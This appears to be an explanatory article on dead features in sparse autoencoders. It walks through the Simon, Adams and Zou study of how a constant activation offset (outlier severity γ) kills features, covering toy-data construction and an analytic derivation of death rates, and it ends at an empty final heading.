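# Toy data as a test of why sparse autoencoder features die

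## Dead features in sparse autoencoders and the case for artificial data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model. The larger network turns each piece of its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and the individual numbers seldom have a meaning that a person could name. An SAE re-expresses the list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, together with the unit that detects it, is called a feature (or "latent" in some papers), and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Many features never switch on for any input. Researchers call these features dead, and in SAEs for some networks they are the majority.

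There are several candidate explanations for why features die. Researchers can test one by building artificial activations in which they set the strength of the suspected cause and hold everything else fixed. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) did this for a large constant offset in the activations, then looked for the same effect in real networks.

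### What a sparse autoencoder computes

SAEs have more features than the activations have coordinates because of the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. As a simple example of overlap, three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart, but they can't all be perpendicular, so each one interferes a little with the other two. The interference stays tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once, and this sparsity also gives an SAE a chance of separating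 the concepts.

The SAE takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and computes $n$ feature values from it, with $n$ larger than $d$:

$$z_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

$$z = S(z_{\text{pre}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a bias $b$ from the activations, takes the dot product of the result with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ (one row $w_i$ per feature), and adds a second bias, $b_{\text{enc}}$. This gives each feature's pre-activation. The function $S$ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero. In the last line, the decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, sums the results and adds $b$ back. Training adjusts the weights and biases so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries (sets of features) of between 512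 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

SAE designs differ mainly in $S$. A ReLU SAE zeroes negative pre-activations and leaves positive ones alone. That isn't very sparse, so the training loss adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the feature values, to push them down. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) instead used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and zeroes the rest. TopK needs no penalty, and the experimenter sets the number of active features directly instead of tuning a penalty to reach the desired average number (L0). Simon and colleagues apply ReLU before TopK, so a negative pre-activation becomes zero even if it is among the $k$ largest. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and keeps a value only if it exceeds that threshold.

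Suppose four features have pre-activations of 3.1, 1.7, 0.4 and −0.2. ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 3.1 and 1.7. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 also keeps those two, but on another input it might keep all four or none, whereas TopK never keeps more than two.

### Dead features and attempts to revive them

A dead feature is one that fires on no input in a large evaluation set. The size of that set is a convention that varies between papers, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. Simon and colleagues use 100,000 held-out examples for their final counts, while Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens (the chunks into which a language model divides text). Bricken and colleagues also found a cluster of features that fired on about one token in ten million and almost never made sense to a reader. These features are useless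 in practice, but a count of dead features can miss them.

A feature in a TopK SAE can die in two ways. A dead-by-ReLU feature has a negative pre-activation on every input, so ReLU always zeroes it. A dead-by-TopK feature has a positive pre-activation on some inputs but never ranks among the $k$ largest. Features in other designs can die in a way similar to the second. For example, a JumpReLU feature's pre-activation can fall below its learned threshold and stay there.

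Either way, ordinary training can't repair the feature directly. Gradient descent changes a weight according to how much the loss would change if the weight moved slightly. When $S$ sets a feature to zero, a slight change to its encoder row still leaves it at zero, so the reconstruction stays the same and the gradient is zero. The decoder column also gets zero gradient, because the SAE multiplies it by zero. A feature that fires rarely can still learn from the inputs where it fires. Since a dead feature has no such inputs, it can come back only if something else in the SAE changes.

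Most obviously, dead features reduce an SAE's capacity. With 70% of features dead, a dictionary of 32,000 features has at most 9,600 in use. Each remaining feature then has to cover more concepts, which, as Simon and colleagues point out, may bring back the superposition that the SAE was supposed to undo. Reconstruction also gets worse, and the dead features still use computing time. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

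Researchers have tried several ways to revive dead features. Resampling, the oldest of the three best-known methods, comes from Bricken and colleagues. They paused training at four points, found the features that had not fired for 12,500 steps, and re-aimed each at an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They gave each reset feature a small encoder weight so that it would fire weakly at first and have little effect on the other features.

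Ghost gradients followed in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), a series of informal research notes. The method runs the dead features through a second pass that replaces ReLU with an exponential function, so even a negative pre-activation produces some output and gradient. It then trains that output to match the error left by the live features.

AuxK, from Gao and colleagues, also trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, but it uses only the highest-ranking dead features (typically 512) and gives this extra loss a small weight, typically 1/32. It increases computation by about 10%, while ghost gradients roughly double it.

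These methods can work well. Gao and colleagues lost up to 90% of features when they applied no remedy. With AuxK and each encoder row initialized parallel to its decoder column, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations. However, all three methods treat death as a training problem and try to revive stuck features. They don't explain why some networks' activations produce many more of these features than others.

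### The same setup on GPT-2 and AlphaFold3

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on networks for language, images, proteins and genomes, using one layer from around the middle of each network. They kept the SAE design, dictionary size and $k$ the same throughout and tuned only the learning rate for each network, keeping the run with the lowest reconstruction error. Almost no features died on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other molecules.

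The share of dead features also varies between layers of a single network. In ESM3, a model trained on protein data, more than 80% of features were dead in early layers and under 20% in later ones, again with the same SAE settings. The network, its training data and its subject are the same across those layers, but the activations differ. This is evidence against attributing the variation in dead features to the difference between proteins and text.

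In the high-death layers, a handful of coordinates took large and nearly constant values on every input. Simon and colleagues call these dimension-level outliers, shortened here to outlier dimensions. They are easy to confuse with the outliers that cause trouble in quantization, the practice of storing a network's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Those outliers are isolated spikes on particular tokens. Suppose one coordinate has the values 50, 51, 49 and 50 on four tokens, and another has the values 0, 1, 200 and −1. Both have a mean of 50. The first is an outlier dimension because its standard deviation is only about 0.7, which makes its mean some 70 times its variation. The second has a standard deviation of about 87, larger than its mean, so it is a spike. The two literatures are less separate than this example suggests, because Simon and colleagues elsewhere describe their outliers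 as an instance of the same well-documented tendency of large transformers to develop a few oversized dimensions.

To measure how strong the effect is across a whole layer, they define outlier severity as

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the vector of each coordinate's mean and $\sigma$ the vector of each coordinate's standard deviation. The double bars denote length: square the entries, add them, take the root.

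An example with two coordinates shows what γ measures. Suppose the first has mean 40 and standard deviation 3, and the second has mean 0 and standard deviation 4. The mean vector has length 40 and the vector of standard deviations has length 5 (from 9 + 16 = 25), so γ, the ratio of the two, is 8. In an untrained SAE with zero biases, a feature with encoder row (−0.6, 0.8) has a pre-activation made of two parts. The constant part, the shift, is −0.6 × 40 = −24. The part that varies with the input, the signal, has a standard deviation of about 3.7 if the two coordinates vary independently. The feature fires only if the signal is about six and a half standard deviations above zero. For bell-shaped data this happens less than once in ten billion inputs, so the feature is dead before training begins. A feature at (0.6, 0.8) has a shift of +24 and a positive pre-activation on practically every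 input, so it is not much more informative. Only a feature nearly at right angles to the mean, such as (0, 1), still responds to what the input contains.

Lowering the first coordinate's mean from 40 to 2, with everything else unchanged, reduces γ to 0.4 and shrinks the unlucky feature's shift to −1.2. The feature then has a positive pre-activation on about 37% of inputs.

In the real networks, γ is below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for AlphaFold3, measured after evening out the overall size of each token's activations. These values fit the death rates, and Simon and colleagues derive a formula that predicts the death rate from γ. But two networks that differ in both γ and death rate are far from enough to show that γ causes features to die.

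### Why real networks leave the cause open

GPT-2 and AlphaFold3 differ in many ways, including their training data, architecture, number of coordinates, how many directions account for most of the variance, and how often extreme values occur. Any of these differences might cause features to die, and γ might only be correlated with the cause. Comparing layers within ESM3 removes some of the differences, but the layers still vary in more than their means.

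Several competing explanations exist for why features die. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists poor initial weights, too strong a sparsity penalty, and a few features capturing the common patterns and leaving nothing for the others to represent. A February 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread attributed dead features to the L1 penalty killing them before they reach a useful direction. Bricken and colleagues add high learning rates, small batches and repetitive data.

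Published training recipes don't settle the question either, though two of them give some evidence against the offset account. Gao and colleagues start the bias $b$ at the geometric median of the data, a robust kind of average, which should remove most of a constant offset. They still report those 90% losses in runs without remedies. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) describes a recipe in which every bias starts at zero and nothing is subtracted before the encoder. Fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end, so the team dropped both resampling and ghost gradients. These results don't refute the offset account, because the two recipes differ in sparsity rule, loss function and the network studied, and Anthropic's shares one of Gao and colleagues' two remedies, the matched encoder and decoder.

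Preventing dead features doesn't identify their cause either. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead features in standard ReLU SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, and cuts that to near zero on the language models Pythia and Gemma by constraining how the SAE's weights can change during training. The method doesn't involve outlier dimensions.

The cleaner experiment would be to change only γ, but a trained network has whatever γ its training produced, so researchers can't choose a value for GPT-2. They can add a constant to recorded activations or subtract one. Subtracting the mean is an important test in its own right, but adding a constant already makes the data partly artificial and still leaves the network's true features unknown. Without knowing those features, researchers can't tell what the SAE lost when a feature dies, or whether a revived feature points in the right direction.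 Anthropic's team had this problem even with very small networks that classify handwritten digits. The team reported in January 2024 that the features often looked interpretable, but that it saw no clear sign that they were the "true features" rather than just clusters of similar images.

Toy data avoids these problems because the experimenter controls how it is made. The experimenter plants a known set of directions, mixes a few of them at random to make each artificial activation, and adds a constant offset of any size. Changing the offset changes γ without changing the planted directions or their statistics, so a difference in death rate between two settings has to come from the offset. The experimenter can then compare the SAE's features directly with the planted ones.

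Artificial data can be unrealistic. The planted features are sparse and linear by design, and real activations may have other structure that affects whether features die, so findings from toy data may not carry over. In an early example, Bricken and colleagues tried their autoencoder on toy problems with a constant bias and found that it failed to give the diagnostic plots they were looking for unless they added a learned bias at both the input and the output. They kept that design for their language-model SAEs. Yet the training recipe that Anthropic published in April 2024 no longer subtracts a bias at the input, and it left very few features dead. Perhaps those activations had little offset to begin with, or perhaps the encoder's remaining bias compensated for it. Nobody could have determined which from the toy problems.

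## How toy activations with a chosen outlier severity are made

Simon and colleagues make each artificial activation with a single formula:

$$x = F^\top c + \mu_{\text{outlier}}$$

The matrix $F$ holds 100 true features, the directions that a good SAE should find. Each is a random unit vector in 50 dimensions. The vector $c$ has one coefficient per true feature. For each sample, the program picks five features at random, gives each a random positive coefficient, and sets the other coefficients to zero. It adds up the five features, weighted by their coefficients, then adds the offset $\mu_{\text{outlier}}$, which is the same for every sample. The offset is zero in all but one coordinate, and the experimenter sets γ by choosing the value of that coordinate.

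The sparse part of the formula is the same kind of toy data that the AI safety company Conjecture built in 2022 to find out whether a simple autoencoder could recover known true features. Conjecture described the work in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. According to a replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, the technique worked on the simulated data but struggled on real models. Simon and colleagues add the adjustable constant to this kind of data.

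### What each choice is for

The toy data has twice as many true features as dimensions, so the feature directions overlap, as in superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also uses sparse synthetic features that outnumber the neurons.

The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Two random directions in 50 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.14, ignoring the sign, and a true feature has a cosine of about 0.37 with its closest neighbor among the other 99. Simon and colleagues don't report these values, but they follow from the geometry. The features are fairly crowded. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a much larger synthetic benchmark, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions but still keeps the average cosine between closest neighbors at about 0.15.

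Every sample has exactly five active features, so the experimenter can set the SAE's $k$ to five. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs learn incorrect features when their L0 is wrong, and that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, but it is known for the toy data, so a mismatch can't explain incorrect features unless the data has an offset. In that case, until the SAE's bias has learned the offset, at least one SAE feature has to fire on every input to reconstruct it, which leaves at most four to represent the five true features.

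The program draws each active coefficient from $|\mathcal{N}(0,1)| + 0.5$, the absolute value of a standard normal sample plus 0.5. The result is always positive, like the feature values that an SAE can output. Adding 0.5 keeps an active feature from being so weak that the others hide it. By a rough calculation, the other four active features contribute interference of about 0.4 along any given true feature's direction, so a coefficient of 0.1 would be too small to detect and one of 0.5 is borderline. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made firing strengths more variable, weak firings became hard to distinguish from the noise of overlapping features.

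The default dictionary also has 100 features, one for each true feature, so if 40 learned features die, at least 40 true features have no learned feature to themselves.

Real networks have a handful of outlier dimensions, but the toy data has one. The number of outlier dimensions makes no difference at initialization, because the shifts that randomly oriented features receive depend only on the offset's length. For example, Simon and colleagues note that one dimension with a mean of 1000 and ten dimensions with means of 316 have the same γ and the same predicted death rate. The number could matter later in training. Common optimizers such as Adam adjust each coordinate of the bias separately, in steps of limited size, so a bias would plausibly reach 316 in ten coordinates sooner than 1000 in one. The toy data can't be used to test this because its offset is always in one coordinate.

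### How large an offset gives a chosen γ

Simon and colleagues report that γ ranges from about 1 to 50 in their toy data, but they don't give the offsets that produce this range. The following calculation is therefore not theirs, though all its inputs come from their recipe.

A constant has no variation, so the denominator of γ, $\lVert\sigma\rVert$, comes entirely from the sparse part. An active coefficient has an average of about 1.30 and an average square of about 2.05. Each true feature is active in 5% of samples. Counting the zeros, the variance of its coefficient is

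$$0.05 \times 2.05 - (0.05 \times 1.30)^2 \approx 0.098$$

All 100 directions have length 1 and their overlaps roughly cancel, so the total variance is about 9.8. $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ is the square root of this, about 3.13.

The numerator is nearly equal to the offset. The sparse part also has a small mean, because its coefficients are all positive, but the length of that mean is only about 0.65. It puts γ at about 0.2 when the offset is zero and has little effect when the offset is large. A γ of 20 requires an offset of about 20 × 3.13, or 63, and a γ of 40 requires about 125. The full range of γ from 1 to 50 corresponds to offsets between about 3 and 157.

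These values are extreme for the one coordinate involved. The variation spreads roughly evenly over the 50 coordinates, so each has a standard deviation of about 0.44. At γ = 20, the outlier coordinate has a mean of 63, about 140 times its standard deviation. γ is smaller than this ratio because it compares the mean with the variation of the whole activation.

### Raising the offset or shrinking the variation

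Raising the offset increases γ, but it also increases the offset's absolute size, so either could be responsible if more features die. Shrinking the variation increases γ while keeping the offset fixed. Simon and colleagues tried both methods. For the second, they fixed the offset at 50, which gives γ = 10 when $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ is 5 and γ = 50 when $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ is 1. Death rates at initialization followed the same curves with both methods. If they depended only on the offset's absolute size, they would have stayed the same when the offset was fixed.

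I̶t is tempting to read this as strong evidence for the ratio, but the result could hardly have come out otherwise.

In an untrained SAE with zero biases, multiplying every activation by ten multiplies every pre-activation by ten. Negative values stay negative and the ranking stays the same, so the same features are dead. For example, dividing activations with an offset of 500 and $\lVert\sigma\rVert = 10$ by ten gives an offset of 50 and $\lVert\sigma\rVert = 1$. As long as $\sigma$ shrinks by the same factor in every coordinate, the two sweeps differ only in scale, so their agreement mostly confirms that the code works.

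This equivalence does not hold during training. The learning rate limits how far a bias can move in one step, so an offset of 500 takes longer to learn than an offset of 50 even if γ is identical. It is therefore useful to control the offset and $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ separately. Simon and colleagues held γ at 20 by increasing the offset's length from 10 to 200 and $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ from 0.5 to 10, and found that recovery slows as the absolute offset grows. So γ determines how many features start out dead, but not how quickly they recover.

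### Measuring death and recovery

Simon and colleagues used 100,000 held-out samples for their final counts because measured death rates level off at about that number. This is more than enough for the toy data, where every true feature is active in 5% of samples, or about 5,000 times in 100,000. A learned feature that tracks a true one can't be missed, so dead features are easy to distinguish from rare ones, which is harder to do in language models.

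During training they keep a running count and treat a feature as dead if it hasn't fired for 256,000 examples, or about 62 batches of 4,096. The two counts can give different results for features that fire very rarely. A feature that fires once in 100,000 samples on average has a 37% chance of looking dead in the held-out test but only an 8% chance in the training window. Both counts include dead-by-ReLU and dead-by-TopK features, and separating these requires looking at the pre-activations.

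A live feature can still point in the wrong direction. To check this, Simon and colleagues use mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), also used in the replication of Conjecture's work. For each true feature, they find the highest cosine similarity to any learned feature, then average these values over all the true features. Tristan Hume of Anthropic, commenting on Conjecture's report, liked that the measure's scale from 0 to 1 is easy to understand.

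However, even random directions score well above zero on that scale. A dictionary of 100 random directions in 50 dimensions scores about 0.35, because with 100 tries one of them usually lies fairly close to any given true feature. A dictionary of 8,192 scores about 0.5. Both scores are again estimates from the geometry, not figures from the paper. Dead features can contribute to the score too, since it uses the best match among all dictionary directions, whether or not the feature ever fires. At γ = 40, Simon and colleagues report an MMCS of 0.38 for an ordinary SAE and 0.97 for one whose bias starts at the activations' typical value. If the 0.38 comes from the default dictionary of 100, the ordinary SAE scored barely higher than an untrained one.

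MMCS also lets one learned feature match several true ones. Suppose two true features are at right angles, and an SAE learns one feature exactly halfway between them and another perpendicular to both true features. The halfway feature has a cosine of 0.71 with each true feature, so MMCS is 0.71. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned feature with at most one true feature and chooses the best overall pairing. In this example MCC is 0.35, half of 0.71, because the second learned feature matches neither true feature.

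### Settings that change between experiments

The defaults apply to only some of the toy experiments.

| Toy experiment | Dimensions | Dictionary size | k | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default setup | 50 | 100 | 5 | Offset |
| Sweep over dictionary size and k | 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 5 to 100 | Offset |
| Same sweep, offset fixed at 50 | 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 5 to 100 | Variation |
| Learning-rate sweep at γ = 40 | Default | 8,192 | 64 | Learning rate and preprocessing |

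Death rates from different rows don't belong in one average because the maximum rate depends on $k$ and the number of features. At very high γ, an untrained TopK SAE picks the same $k$ features on every input, and all the others are dead. That makes 95% of features dead with $k = 5$ and 100 features, and 99.2% with $k = 64$ and 8,192 features. Simon and colleagues' main plot of toy death rates against γ marks the ceiling at 99.2%, so it seems to use the larger setup, although their appendix lists the smaller one as the default.

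The same percentage of dead features can also have very different consequences in SAEs of different sizes. With 84% of its features dead, the default SAE has 16 live features for 100 true ones and can't give each its own. At the same percentage, an SAE with 8,192 features would still have about 1,300 alive, 13 times the number of true features in the default recipe, so it may have lost only features it didn't need.

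The training set size stays fixed at its default of 1,000,000 samples. Two million steps at 4,096 samples each go through the set about 8,000 times. Repetitive data is one suspected cause of feature death, but for a given number of steps the repetition is the same at every γ, so it can't explain differences between γ values.

### What the recipe leaves out

The true features in this data are almost independent, though having exactly five active makes any two very slightly less likely to occur together. Real concepts tend to co-occur, and researchers have built this into toy data before. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) follows the Conjecture work and sorts its true features into groups to make them correlated. Hume said his own team had used only uncorrelated features with uniform frequency, as do Simon and colleagues. Chanin and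 Garriga-Alonso add hierarchy, so that a feature for "golden retriever" can fire only when the one for "dog" does. They found that stronger correlations improved reconstruction but made individual features slightly worse detectors of the true ones, which fits earlier evidence that SAEs blend correlated features into one. Blending might leave other learned features unused, but this toy data cannot show that.

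Every true feature is also equally common, appearing about 5,000 times in 100,000 samples. In SynthSAEBench, the base firing probabilities range from 40% down to 0.05%, and a feature at the low end would appear about 50 times in the same number of samples. Some concepts in language are far rarer than that.

Two further omissions affect death rates more directly, in opposite directions. The toy coefficients come from a bell curve, so very large values almost never occur. Some layers of ESM3 do have such values, and Simon and colleagues found that they occasionally push an otherwise dead feature above zero. Toy data therefore exaggerates death for layers like these. But the toy data also spreads its variance over all 50 dimensions, and by a rough estimate the strongest direction has only about three times the average variance. In Evo1, a model of genomes, four directions out of 4,096 carry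 99% of the variance, and many features die there even without an offset, so raising the toy offset can't reproduce those deaths.

Toy activations also have nearly equal lengths. At γ = 20, they are all about 63 long, varying by roughly a percent. In some vision models, token activations vary widely in length, so measuring γ on real networks requires a normalization step that the toy data doesn't need.

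Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has correlated, hierarchical features that occur with unequal frequencies. However, its constant vector has a length of only 0.5, compared with an average activation length of 28, so the benchmark doesn't test a large offset. Combining these features with a large offset should be easy because the open-source library that the benchmark extends, described in SAELens' *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, already includes a bias term in its generator.

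## Deriving the death rate from outlier severity

Simon and colleagues found that most features in their high-γ SAEs were dead before training began. They had expected outliers to kill features gradually by distorting the gradients. An untrained SAE consists of random directions with zero biases, so its death rate can be calculated analytically. The calculation uses γ, the number of evaluation samples and, if the SAE uses TopK, the share of features that may fire at once.

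### The spread of the shift and the signal

With zero biases, a feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder row $w_i$ with the activation $x$. Writing $x$ as the mean plus a deviation from the mean splits this into the two parts from the earlier two-coordinate example:

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift } s_i} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal } r_i}$$

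To get the shift's distribution across features, Simon and colleagues start from how the program draws an encoder row: it takes a vector $g$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers and divides it by its length. Before the division, $g \cdot \mu$ is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is exactly normal with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert$. The length of $g$ is close to $\sqrt{d}$ when $d$ is large, so the division leaves

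$$s_i \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{d}\right)$$

This approximation introduces very little error, even in the toy data's 50 dimensions. The variance of the shift is exactly $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/d$ in any number of dimensions, and its distribution differs from a normal distribution only in having slightly thinner tails.

The same argument gives the size of the signal. For one fixed input, the signal's variance across features is $\lVert x - \mu\rVert^2/d$. The average of $\lVert x - \mu\rVert^2$ over all inputs is the sum of the coordinates' variances, which is $\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. A typical signal therefore has standard deviation

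$$\sigma_r = \frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The standard deviation of the shifts divided by that of the signals is $\lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, which is γ. In the toy data at γ = 20, the offset of about 63 gives the shifts a standard deviation of about 8.9, compared with about 0.44 for the signals.

### When no input can rescue a feature

A feature with a negative shift is alive if at least one input has a signal large enough to bring the pre-activation above zero. If the shift is $-t$, the signal must exceed $t$. If signals are normal, the probability of this for a given input is $1 - \Phi(t/\sigma_r)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $z$. The expected number of such inputs among $N$ evaluation samples is $N$ times this probability.

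Simon and colleagues put the boundary between life and death where the expected number is one:

$$N\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sigma_r}\right)\right] = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = C\,\sigma_r, \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

For their 100,000 samples, $C$ is 4.26. A feature counts as dead if its shift is more than 4.26 signal standard deviations below zero.

What remains is the fraction of features with a shift that low. The shifts have standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, so

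$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = P\!\left(s_i < -C\,\frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-C\,\frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}}{\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The two factors of $\sqrt{d}$ cancel, so γ can be compared between AlphaFold3, which has 384 dimensions, and Evo1, which has 4,096. In the toy data at γ = 20, the boundary is at −4.26 × 0.44, or about −1.9. This is 0.21 standard deviations below the average shift of zero, so 41.6% of features fall below it.

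The boundary is a simplification, since a feature exactly on it still has a 37% chance of being dead, but the resulting error is small. At γ = 1, shifts and signals have the same distribution, so a feature is dead only if its negated shift is the largest of $N + 1$ draws from that distribution. The probability of this is $1/(N+1)$, while the formula gives $\Phi(-C)$, which is $1/N$ by the definition of $C$. At larger γ, only a small share of features are close enough to the boundary to be in doubt.

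The choice of $N$ matters more, at least at low γ. As $N$ goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the predicted death rate falls from 3.1% to 0.9% at γ = 2, but only from 40% to 38% at γ = 15. Simon and colleagues point out that $C$ only rises from 3.7 to 4.8 over this range and conclude that the predictions barely depend on $N$, which is right at γ = 15 but not at γ = 2. Whether a moderately offset layer has a few percent of its features dead-by-ReLU therefore depends partly on how long the experimenter waits for them to fire.

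As γ falls toward zero, $-C/\gamma$ goes to minus infinity and the death rate falls to zero. As γ grows, $-C/\gamma$ approaches zero and the death rate approaches 50%, because only the sign of the shift still matters and a random direction is equally likely to point toward the mean or away from it. The rate approaches this limit slowly, reaching only 46.6% at γ = 50, the top of the toy range.

By the same symmetry, as many features are positive on every input as are negative on every input. At γ = 20, only about 17% of features have a sign that depends on the input, so a ReLU SAE starts with nearly half its dictionary always off and nearly half always on.

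### The harder threshold in a TopK SAE

In a TopK SAE, a feature also has to be among the $k$ largest on at least one input. The value it has to beat depends on what the other features do on that input, which is awkward, but at high γ this dependence nearly disappears. The shifts are spread γ times as widely as the signals, so the features with the largest shifts win on practically every input. The value to beat is then approximately the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ features exceed:

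$$\tau_k = t_k \cdot \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. A feature survives if the largest of its $N$ signals can lift it from its shift to $\tau_k$. Replacing zero with $\tau_k$ in the earlier argument gives

$$P(\text{dead in a TopK SAE}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Simon and colleagues label this rate dead-by-TopK, but it includes the dead-by-ReLU features, since a feature that never exceeds zero never exceeds $\tau_k$. Adding the two rates would count those features twice. The dead-by-TopK rate minus the dead-by-ReLU rate gives the share of features that are positive on some input but never exceed $\tau_k$.

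As γ grows, the formula approaches $\Phi(t_k)$, which is $1 - k/n$. For these settings that is the 99.2% ceiling on the toy plot.

Putting $C = 4.26$ and $t_k = 2.42$ into the two formulas gives these rates for an untrained SAE:

| γ | Dead-by-ReLU | All dead features under TopK | Positive on some input but never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3.2% (unreliable) | unreliable |
| 5 | 19.7% | 94.1% | 74% |
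| 15 | 38.8% | 98.4% | 60% |
| 20 | 41.6% | 98.6% | 57% |

Competition causes most of the deaths. At γ = 5, fewer than one feature in five is stuck below zero, yet only about 480 of the 8,192 features ever fire. At γ = 20 about 113 do, and they share 64 places. Doubling the dictionary to 16,384 features with the same $k$ hardly helps, since the formula leaves about 118 alive. The last column falls as γ rises because more of the features that lose the competition are also below zero. This matters later because features below zero recover differently during training from those that only lose the competition.

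The TopK rate at γ = 1 is unreliable because signals still reshuffle the ranking there. They also raise the value a feature has to beat. On any one input, the shifts and the signals together spread out the pre-activations, so their standard deviation is $\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2}/\sqrt{d}$, whereas the formula includes only the shifts. Simon and colleagues don't correct for this, but multiplying $t_k$ by $\sqrt{1 + 1/\gamma^2}$ does so roughly. The predicted death rate then rises from 3% to about 20% at γ = 1, from 61% to about 72% at γ = 2, from 84% to 87% at γ = 3, and by only about half a percentage point at γ = 5. This fits Simon and colleagues' observation that the TopK curve becomes tight above a γ of about 3. The uncorrected formula probably underestimates the death rate for mildly offset activations.

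### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires encoder rows to start in random directions that are not biased toward or away from the mean. Standard initialization satisfies this, and so does Gao and colleagues' practice of starting each encoder row parallel to its decoder column, as long as the shared direction is random. If the rows instead started out pointing at data samples, almost no feature would be dead-by-ReLU at high γ, because every sample points roughly along the mean and almost every shift would be positive, but features would still compete under TopK.

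The biases have to start at zero. If $b$ starts at the mean instead, the shift vanishes and the formula no longer applies.

Of the derivation's assumptions, the independence of the evaluation samples matters least. Neighboring tokens in a text resemble each other, so 100,000 of them give a feature fewer independent chances to fire than 100,000 unrelated tokens would. Even if they were equivalent to only 10,000 independent tokens, $C$ would fall from 4.26 to 3.72, and the rates at high γ would change by a percentage point or two.

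The derivation depends most on the assumption that each feature's signal is normally distributed over the inputs. The argument above for the signal's size fixes one input and varies the feature, but whether a feature dies depends on how far its signal ranges as the inputs change. A random encoder row doesn't guarantee that a fixed feature's signal is normally distributed over those inputs.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that if the data vectors have nearly equal lengths and most pairs are nearly at right angles, then most one-dimensional projections of the data look close to normal, whatever structure the data have. A feature's signal is such a projection. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) builds on this result. For a fixed number of dimensions, it bounds the error in the average of any bounded, gently varying function of the projection.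 The error is typically of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ or smaller, and the bound gets worse when a single direction carries much of the variance.

This supports the assumption for typical inputs but not for extreme ones, and the formula depends on the extreme ones because the one input in 100,000 with the largest signal sets $C$. In 50 dimensions, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.14, and an average with an error of about that size puts almost no limit on how such rare inputs behave.

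The lengths can also differ. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) covers this more general case, in which most projections look like a mixture of normal distributions with different widths, and shows that Diaconis and Freedman's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Such a mixture has heavier tails than a single normal distribution with the same variance. Its largest signals are therefore larger, so features that the formula counts as dead-by-ReLU stay alive. This happens in some layers of real protein models.

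Finally, the derivation assumes that every feature has the same signal standard deviation, $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. This is a good approximation when the variance is spread over many directions. When a few directions hold nearly all of it, as in Evo1, features that line up with those directions have much larger signals than the rest, and γ does not account for the resulting deaths.

### What the toy data add to the proof

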